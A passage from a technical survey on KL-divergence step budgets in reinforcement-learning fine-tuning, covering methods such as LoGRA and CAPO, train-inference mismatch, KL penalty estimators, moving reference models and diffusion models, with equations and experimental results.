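| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0% | 70.6% | 0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

TROLL's gains over clipping are large for PPO and REINFORCE++ but almost vanish for GRPO and Dr. GRPO outside the training collection. GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response, diverged under clipping and scored zero, so that comparison doesn't measure TROLL's usual benefit. On code generation, TROLL beat clipping by 7 to 18 points across Qwen3 models of different sizes.

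TROLL projected about as many tokens as clipping cut off, so a stricter limit on more tokens doesn't explain the improvement. A tighter KL limit slowed training but didn't change the final success rate, while a looser one lowered it. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters and didn't include mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

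### Predicting the KL before taking the step

DPPO, BandPO and TROLL, like PPO, leave the first gradient step of an update unrestricted if the policy starts as an exact copy of the sampling policy. In that case, they have no effect when training takes only one step per batch. LoGRA, from October 2026, limits the first step too, because it predicts the divergence before changing the model.

Zhang and colleagues developed LoGRA mainly to save memory. The full gradient for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 64 MiB. LoGRA multiplies the gradient by a thin random matrix as it accumulates, which compresses it to 1 MiB at rank 64, then multiplies back to get an update. This update only roughly matches the full gradient. At rank 256, their average cosine similarity was about 0.35, so only around an eighth of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest can still change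 the policy, which is a good reason to check the size of the change.

The check has three stages:

1. LoGRA selects some of the responses in the batch and computes how fast each logit would change along the proposed update.
2. The score-variance formula turns those rates into $q$, the predicted KL divergence per token if the update is applied in full.
3. LoGRA multiplies the update by $\alpha=\min\big(\alpha_{\max},\sqrt{\delta/q}\big)$, where $\delta$ is the budget.

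An update with four times the permitted divergence shrinks to half its size. The update in the earlier three-token example had a predicted divergence of 0.00305 nats, so with a budget of 0.00015 nats, LoGRA would shrink it to 22% of its size.

The rule can also lengthen an update. If the predicted divergence is a quarter of the budget, LoGRA doubles the step unless doubling would exceed the limit $\alpha_{\max}$. The budget therefore acts as a target as well as a cap, much as it does when TRPO sets its step length. TRPO then measures the actual divergence and shortens the step if necessary. LoGRA's basic rule has no such correction, so the actual divergence can end up above or below the budget when the quadratic approximation is inaccurate.

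Zhang and colleagues tested whether the control helped by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under four settings, with two random seeds for each. They averaged accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over steps 700 to 800.

| Step control | Accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed update length, no KL control | 70.30% | 774 tokens |
| Constant budget, 0.0015 nats | 63.43% | 976 tokens |
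| Constant budget, 0.00015 nats | 71.03% | 858 tokens |
| Budget falling from 0.0002 towards 0.00002 nats | 71.47% | 832 tokens |

The drop of about 7 points at the largest budget is probably real. In the paper's other experiments with this model, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point across seeds. If these runs varied as much, the difference between two settings, each averaged over two runs, would also have a standard error of about 1 point. The gaps between the other three settings are 0.4 to 1.2 points, too small to rank them.

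The runs without KL control restricted the step in a different way, by scaling every update to 0.00006 of the weights' size, so the comparison has no unrestricted baseline. The falling budget also hardly differed from the small constant one. It followed a cosine curve over 1,500 steps, so by step 800 it had fallen only to about 0.0001 nats.

The experiment shows that a budget can be too large even when it is well below the 0.01 nats per action that TRPO used on simulated robots. It doesn't show that predicting the KL works better than a well-chosen fixed step. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the results don't establish that KL control is necessary for stability.

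LoGRA's main runs combined the step control with compression and an adaptive optimiser. On the same model, LoGRA reached a peak accuracy of 67.9% and ordinary Adam reached 63.8%, with LoGRA using 22% less memory. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were equally accurate and LoGRA used 46% less memory. A 27-billion-parameter model improved from 39.7% to 62.9% on hard reasoning puzzles over more than 1,100 steps, without a lasting collapse. For that run, LoGRA estimated the divergence by measuring KL directly on trial updates instead of using the variance formula. None of these runs was compared with one that differed only in the step control.

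### Removing the tokens that cause the shift

LoGRA shortens an update without changing its direction. Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO; Melo et al.) leaves out the tokens that would cause a large shift, which does change the direction.

CAPO makes its predictions from the network's final layer. There, the gradient for a sampled token is the product of two lists of numbers: the layer's inputs, and the difference between the token actually chosen and the predicted probabilities. Programs can therefore compute it separately for each token at little expense. Besides the policy shift, CAPO predicts the change in the objective,

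$$g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the expected reward. The second term can be negative enough to outweigh the first, in which case a step along the gradient makes the policy worse. After dropping the tokens that exceed its limits on either quantity, CAPO computes the real gradient from the rest.

CAPO matched the accuracy GRPO reached at its usual conservative settings, with up to 30 times fewer samples. It did so using a high learning rate and small batches, which made GRPO collapse. Much of the saving comes from these settings, since smaller batches and longer steps need fewer responses to cover the same distance. CAPO's contribution was to keep training stable at those settings. Melo and colleagues also prove that the policy improves at each step under certain assumptions, provided the limits are small enough for the neglected cubic terms not to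 matter.

### When two programs compute the same policy

All these methods compare the new policy with the sampling policy, but in practice the sampling policy has two versions, because developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference at Google. The sampler produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole batches of finished text. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly, and identical weights give a token two different probabilities.

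The probability ratio is then no longer 1 at the start of an update. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same weights. The ratios fluctuated widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences in probability were much steadier. Rounding alone can therefore cause clipping to remove a rare token's gradient.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) recounts an extreme case from the company Fireworks. In a run with the model GLM-5.2, the two programs differed by a KL divergence of about 0.013, clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the programs computed identical probabilities, clipping discarded nothing and training stayed stable. If the 0.013 is a per-token figure in nats, the mismatch was larger than TRPO's whole step budget before the weights had changed at all.

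A budget can limit the change from the old probabilities that the sampler recorded or from those that the training software recomputes. Many training programs use the recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues found that DPPO collapsed with the recomputed probabilities but was stable with the recorded ones. When the budget is measured from the recomputed probabilities, the gap between the sampler and the training software can still grow. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

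In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabinin (2026) attributes most of the instability to a bias that builds up step by step. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged only if the responses come from the policy being trained. If they come from another program with slightly different probabilities, the log-probability gradients no longer average to zero, and even a constant reward pushes the weights in some direction. This push can persist across updates, and when steps share a direction, the resulting KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. Ryabinin's correction cancels the push. In models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, the correction alone matched or beat importance weights when the sampler used lower-precision numbers.

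### The case for unclipped weights

Ryabinin considers it impractical to remove the mismatch completely because that would slow sampling too much, but others have since done so. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated exact agreement on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in November 2025. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report it for much larger models, with sampling only 8.7% slower on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

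*REINFORCE Zero*, a November 2026 paper from NVIDIA Research and Inferact, questions the need for clipping. It concerns asynchronous training, in which the sampler keeps generating responses while the trainer updates the weights. This saves time, but the responses come from an older policy. The lag is the number of updates between that policy and the current one.

*REINFORCE Zero* separates the difference caused by lag from the difference caused by mismatch between the programs. Importance weights can correct for lag, which changes the policy smoothly, but not for the mismatch, which fluctuates. The paper finds that once the programs agree exactly, importance weights are sufficient without clipping or any other rule that rejects samples. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates. In tasks with tools, the model still learned at a lag of 64, and steps were completed 2.4 times as fast as in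 synchronous training with the same exact agreement.

The collapse of training with unclipped weights in Qi and colleagues' experiments doesn't contradict this, because their sampler and trainer assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. Their conclusion that a trust region is essential even at low learning rates may hold only when there is such a mismatch.

Even with these weights, a step can be too large. *REINFORCE Zero* multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio. This corrects for how often the old policy would have chosen the token, but not for how often it would have reached the context. Correcting for the context would require the product of all the earlier ratios. The method therefore follows the same surrogate as TRPO and PPO, which becomes less accurate as the policies move apart.

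Without clipping, the learning rate and the optimiser still limit how far each update moves the weights. With Adam and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, for example, no weight can move by more than a few millionths per step, however large an importance weight becomes. At a lag of 64, the steps have to be very small to keep the total change within 0.01 nats per token. Each update could use only about 0.0000024 nats if all 64 went in the same direction, or about 0.00016 if their directions were unrelated, which is close to the small budget that worked for LoGRA. Stable training at this lag is therefore evidence that clipping is unnecessary when steps are small, but it does not show what would happen at higher learning rates.

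Large importance weights also give a few tokens too much influence over the update. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01% to 1% has a weight of 100, so it counts as much as 100 tokens whose probability hasn't changed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that old samples often produce such extreme weights, which let a few responses dominate the update. Clipping and masking helped when the lag between sampling and training was short but weren't reliable when it was long. The researchers' own method, which reduces the variance of the gradient, stayed stable with samples 128 steps old.

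In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) also report extreme gradients from full importance weights. Old samples or mismatched software could have contributed to these, since their work addresses both. Ryabinin's correction made the gradients much smaller, but training could still fail once the policy had moved far from the one that generated the data. Bai, Ye and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that pulls each next-token distribution back towards the sampling policy's, which their analysis shows improves the convergence guarantees.

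## Does the KL penalty in RLHF limit the size of a step?

Most RLHF programs subtract a KL penalty from the reward. It measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, not from the sampling policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a trust-region penalty. Despite that name, the penalty mainly determines where training would end if it ran long enough, rather than limiting each update. It has no effect on the first gradient step.

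### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that moves one nat further from the base model needs 0.1 more reward to keep the same penalized reward.

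To find the best policy, write both terms as a single average:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. Let $Z(x)$ be its actual sum. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, and the objective becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

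The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity is also useful when the network can't represent $\pi_\beta$. Training then aims for the policy with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ among those the network can represent.

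Suppose correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the optimum, the odds of a correct response over a wrong one are $e^2\approx7.4$ times what they were in the base model. The relative probabilities of two correct responses don't change. The formula for the optimal policy contains neither the learning rate nor the number of steps, so $\beta$ helps determine that policy but doesn't fix how fast training moves towards it.

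### No pull at the base model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give the gradient of the divergence as

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

At the base model, the log ratio is zero for every response, so the penalty's gradient is zero however large $\beta$ is. The first step is therefore the same as it would be without a penalty.

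Tokens A and B again start at 50% each, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns nothing. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalized objective is highest when A has a probability of 88%. With a learning rate of 8, the first step still takes A to 98%, and the second only brings it back to 97.6%, because the probability of a nearly certain token barely responds to changes in its logit.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use the quadratic approximation to write the divergence's gradient as roughly $F(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, so the penalty acts like a spring, pulling harder as the policy moves away from the base model. A strong penalty can make steps too large. With learning rate $\eta$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, a plain gradient step on the penalty alone multiplies the distance from the base model by $1-\eta\beta\lambda$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. For the silver coin's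 parameter, which had a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5 at $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, so each step overshoots the base model and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Zhang and Ba's condition for stability is $\eta\beta\lambda<2$, assuming that the reward gradient and $F$ change slowly.

Adam further weakens the penalty's influence on step size. If the penalty consistently cancels half of every parameter's gradient, Adam rescales the update to the length it would have had without the penalty.

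### From β to a budget

The optimum's log ratio to the base model is $R/\beta-\log Z$, which has a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\beta^2$ over the base model's responses. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of the change in log probability, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{2\beta^2}.$$

A developer aiming for a total budget of $B$ nats would choose $\beta\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)/2B}$. This is the multiplier $\lambda$ from the formula for the best step when the policy has a separate logit for every response.

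The table tests the approximation on a pass-or-fail reward when the base model passes half the time.

| $\beta$ | Approximate KL | Exact KL | Pass rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.328 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.693 | 99.995% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the approximation is 18 times too high. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with all failing responses removed and the rest scaled up. If the base model passes with probability $p$, the filtered model is $\log(1/p)$ nats away from it, or 0.69 nats when $p$ is 50%. The optimum can't be farther from the base model than this for any $\beta$.

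The approximation can also be far too low. If the base model passes only 1% of the time, the formula gives 0.50 nats at $\beta=0.1$, but the exact figure is 4.56. The reward variance is small at the start and rises as the policy learns to pass, but the formula uses only the starting value.

Once the optimum is close to the filtered model, lowering $\beta$ further barely changes its distance from the base model. At a pass rate of 50%, cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.005 moves the optimum by less than 0.001 nats. Training can still produce a policy much further from the base model than the optimum is. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct answer, to which the base model assigned a probability of 0.1%, is 6.9 nats away.

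Dymetman gives an example of how a weak penalty can favour such narrow policies. A base model has five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the probability. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the narrow policy scores higher on the penalised objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at a small enough $\beta$, but a network may not be able to represent it.

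### Penalty, hard constraint and adaptive β

A hard constraint fixes the divergence limit instead of the penalty coefficient $\beta$. If the limit $B$ is below the ceiling, the best policy within $B$ nats of the base model has the same form $\pi_\beta$, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $B$.

A penalty and a constraint that start with the same optimum can have different optima when the rewards change. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't move the constrained optimum, but with a fixed $\beta$ it multiplies the penalized optimum's divergence by 100 as long as the approximation holds. With a fixed $\beta$, the optimum also moves further on some prompts than on others. At $\beta=2$, it moves 0.030 nats on a prompt with a 50% pass rate but only about 0.002 nats on one with a 1% pass rate. GRPO evens this out by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards,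 which makes the approximate divergence $1/(2\beta^2)$ for every prompt.

Enforcing a constraint takes more work than adding a penalty, and even then the first update can use the entire total budget.

As a compromise, a program can adapt $\beta$ by applying PPO's rule, which halves or doubles $\beta$ when the divergence misses a target, to the divergence from the base model. But this divergence builds up over many updates, so it starts below the target because training has just begun. If the rule halves $\beta$ after each of the first ten batches, $\beta$ falls to less than a thousandth of its initial value, and the penalty is almost gone by the time the policy reaches the target. Smaller adjustments reduce this problem. The rule can also fail because the optimum's divergence has a ceiling. With a 50% pass rate, that ceiling is below a target of 1 nat, so no value of $\beta$ puts the optimum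 on target and the rule may keep lowering $\beta$ towards zero.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

A program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled outcome, three estimators are common:

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

The table shows their values when the base model is a fair coin and the policy is one that lands heads 60% of the time. The true divergence is 0.0201 nats.

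| Estimator | Value for heads | Value for tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| $k_2$ | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 |
| $k_3$ | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 |

$k_1$ is right on average, but single samples are about ten times too large and can be negative. $k_2$ varies less but is slightly biased. $k_3$ is right on average, never negative, and varies little here. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that its variance can become infinite when the two policies differ greatly on rare outcomes. Their main objection is that training uses the penalty's gradient, and an estimator with accurate values can have the wrong gradient.

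### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract $\beta$ times the KL estimate from the reward, as RLHF with PPO usually does. The policy gradient then multiplies the estimate by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The program can instead add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Automatic differentiation omits the effect of changing the policy on which outcomes it samples, so the two placements give different gradients. Tang and Munos found incorrect versions of the loss in several open-source projects.

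Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient. If $k_1$ is in the loss instead, its derivative is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, because the base model's probabilities are constants. This derivative averages to zero, so the term adds noise without pulling the policy toward the base model. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the log ratio times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is also correct. Differentiating $k_3$ replaces the log ratio with $1-w$, which gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

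Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations on language models. The table shows their results alongside the average gradients for the coin, taken with respect to its log-odds. A positive gradient means the penalty pulls the coin back towards 50%.

| Estimator and placement | Coin at 60% | Coin at 98% | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
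| $k_1$ in reward | 0.097 | 0.071 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at some $\beta$ |
| $k_2$ in loss | 0.097 | 0.071 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in loss | 0.100 | 0.482 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in reward | −0.003 | −0.411 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the coin away from the base model. Because $k_3$ is always positive and is largest for outcomes that the policy has made rarer, subtracting it from the reward makes those outcomes rarer still. The push gets stronger as the policy drifts further, which would explain the collapse.

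Liu and colleagues describe $k_3$ in the loss as too weak for outcomes that have become more likely and explosive for those that have become rarer. An outcome that has become ten times as likely gets a weight of 0.9 when the correct weight is 2.3, and one that has become a hundred times rarer gets −99 when the correct weight is −4.6. For the coin at 98%, the average pull is nearly seven times the correct one, and almost all of it comes from tails. Only about 14% of groups of eight samples include tails, so the penalty has little effect in most groups and a very large effect in the rest.

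Liu and colleagues compared the losses on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and $\beta=0.5$. Training with $k_1$ in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty. The $k_2$ loss kept the policy closer to the base model than $k_3$ did and made the rewards steadier.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Using $k_1$ in the reward worked better than using $k_3$ in the loss, the other stable combination. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science subjects.

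Zhang and Ba instead recommend putting the penalty in the loss, one token at a time, for long reasoning and tool use. With $k_1$ in the reward, the penalty on each token includes the log ratios of all the tokens after it. That is correct for the divergence of the whole response, but noisy when the response is long. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, WARP, which uses a response-level penalty, averaged 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so the best choice may depend on response length.

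Zhang and Ba estimate the divergence with less noise by computing it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and sampling one more token to represent the rest. In their search experiments, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3% when they put the base-like reference first in the divergence, and to 36.4% in the usual order. These runs also used a reference model that moved during training.

### Moving the reference model

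A fixed reference can stall training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the base model finds a best response within about six attempts on average. Policy gradient training first shifts probability towards responses that are good but not the best. The reward rises, but the best responses become so rare that they contribute little to the gradient, and progress almost stops. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. A strong penalty would keep the best responses from becoming so rare, but would also prevent the policy from getting that close to the best reward.

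The paper's remedy is to reset the reference periodically to the latest policy. If training fully solved the penalised problem before every reset, the policy after $t$ stages would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{tR/\beta}$, which is also the optimum for a fixed reference with a coefficient of $\beta/t$. With $\beta=2$ and an initial pass rate of 50%, each stage moves the policy by about 0.03 nats or less, but the pass rate rises to 62% after one stage, 73% after two, and eventually almost 100%.

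Resets make the penalty more like a step budget, but one that covers a stage of many gradient steps. The penalty's gradient is zero again after each reset, so it still doesn't restrain the first step of the stage. The paper proves that training with resets is efficient for policies whose log probabilities, apart from the normalising term, are linear in fixed features. The proof doesn't cover networks that learn their features.

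*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether lowering $\beta$ works as well as resetting the reference. One set of runs reset the reference at each iteration. Another kept the original reference and divided $\beta$ by the iteration number, which gives the same sequence of optima. The falling $\beta$ did better than a constant one, and resets did best. According to the paper, resets did better because they keep the policy close to outputs for which the reward model has already proved reliable.

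Zhang and Ba let the reference trail behind the policy instead of jumping to it. After each update, the reference's parameters become

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\kappa\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\kappa)\,\theta,$$

with $\kappa$ slightly below 1. This is an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives the method its name. Their equations imply that under a steady reward gradient, the policy settles at a fraction

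$$\frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa+\eta\beta\lambda}$$

of its unpenalised speed in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. If $\kappa$ is 0.99 and $\eta\beta\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty halves the speed. With a fixed reference, $\kappa$ is 1 and the policy eventually stops. A trailing reference therefore limits how fast the policy drifts without limiting how far it can go.

The trailing reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%, and it raised accuracy in the search experiments from 31.2% to 34.8%.

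### Distance from the base model and forgetting

One reason to stay near the base model is to keep abilities that the new reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO across dozens of settings, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. Although none of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty, they left the earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting.

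The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ explained 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% without mentioning that it comes from the classifier.

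In a more direct test, the classifier's new task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and any label with the right parity counted as correct. The researchers worked out which correct labels would move the model least in KL, then used them for supervised training. The model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the low divergence seems to matter more than the training method.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's low divergence to training on the model's own samples. The filtered model, which keeps only the original model's correct responses, is the closest policy to the original that always answers correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest such policy.

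Plain gradient steps can depart from this ideal. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and wrong responses make up the rest. If the policy has a separate logit for each response, a plain gradient step raises the likelier correct response's logit four times as much as the other's, so the 4-to-1 ratio between their probabilities widens, whereas a natural gradient step would preserve it.

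*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less.

These studies support monitoring the divergence, but they don't show that a penalty reduces forgetting. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ lowered scores on both the mathematics tasks and the science subjects outside the training data.

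### Whether to keep the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty when training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. It argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also checks answers with a rule instead of a learned reward model. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition reached 50%, compared with 30% in the team's first GRPO run. The paper credits the improvement to five other changes and doesn't test the penalty separately, so the result shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

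Liu and colleagues' experiments give some direct evidence that the penalty slows learning. Both effective versions lowered the training reward compared with no penalty, as expected if the penalty trades reward for closeness to the reference model. At $\beta=0.5$, the reduction was large.

Zhang and Ba found that a small positive $\beta$ was necessary to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights. *DAPO* succeeded without a penalty, which suggests that the need for one depends on the model and the rest of the training recipe. The penalty is also easier to justify when the reward comes from an imperfect reward model, whose errors the policy can exploit.

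The penalty can also stabilize training on old samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable at $\beta=0.005$ with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. The penalty may have indirectly limited the distance between the sampling policy and the current one by keeping both near the base model. If $F$ is constant and both policies are within $B$ nats of the base model, they are at most $4B$ nats from each other. This limit is loose for a single update, but it applies however many updates separate the two policies.

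## How do KL budgets apply to diffusion and flow models?

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in a series of small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and computes the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The sampler draws a slightly less noisy image from that distribution. Reward fine-tuning treats each draw as an action and the network's three inputs as the state, and the reward arrives after the last step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses this view because the probability of a finished image is intractable, while the probability of each step is an ordinary Gaussian density. The policy gradient then adds up the log-probability gradients of the steps, as it does for the tokens of a response.

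### The KL divergence of one step

Suppose two policies give a step the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The normalising constants cancel in the log ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}=\frac{\|x-\mu_2\|^2-\|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A sample from the first policy is $x=\mu_1+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The numerator then equals $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+2\sigma\,\varepsilon^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, and its second term averages to zero. So

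$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

As with the one-dimensional Gaussian policy earlier, the divergence is exactly quadratic in the difference between the means and the same in either order. It isn't exactly quadratic in the change to the network's weights, because the mean is a nonlinear function of them, so $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ still only approximates the KL of a weight update.

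The squared distance is a sum over all coordinates. If an image has 65,536 coordinates and the mean moves by a thousandth of $\sigma$ in each, the step's KL is 0.033 nats. Averaging over coordinates instead would give a figure 65,536 times smaller, which makes KL values from different papers hard to compare.

### From the steps to the finished image

By the chain rule, the KL between two policies' whole paths from noise to image is the sum of the KL divergences at each step, each averaged over the noisy images that the first policy reaches. This sum is an upper bound on the KL between the finished images, because discarding the rest of the path can't increase a KL divergence. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proved this bound for diffusion models.

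The sum of the per-step KLs can be a loose bound on the KL between final outputs. Suppose a base model generates a one-dimensional "image" in two steps. It draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0, then draws the final output from a normal distribution centred on that number, both with a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to both means, each step has a KL of 0.02 nats, and the KL between the final outputs equals the sum, 0.04. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 in the first step and subtracts 0.2 in the second, the sum is still 0.04, but the final outputs have the same distribution as before, so the KL between them is 0.

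*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, measured the KL between paths and the KL between final outputs on artificial data. On mixtures of Gaussians in 2, 8 and 16 dimensions, the output KL was always at least about 40% of the path KL. On three other two-dimensional shapes, it was sometimes much less. In one case, the path KL was 2.72 nats and the output KL was only 0.63. A budget on the path KL is therefore safe, but it can restrict the outputs several times more than its size suggests.

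### Why a deterministic sampler needs noise

Many recent image generators are flow models. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move. The sampler starts from random noise and follows this velocity without adding more noise, so each step has only one possible outcome. If fine-tuning changes that outcome at all, the step's KL is infinite, consistent with the formula as $\sigma$ goes to zero. A per-step budget therefore isn't useful, although the KL between the distributions of finished images can still be finite because the starting noise is random.

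*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to every sampling step and adjusts the mean to compensate. In the limit of small steps, the original model's noisy images then keep the same distribution at every stage. The noise also lets the model try different images from the same start, which reinforcement learning requires. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes the same conflict between deterministic sampling and exploration, but its method avoids converting the deterministic sampler into a noisy one.

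Let $t$ run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and let $a$ be the noise level. Substituting Flow-GRPO's noise schedule into the Gaussian formula gives a step KL of

$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2,$$

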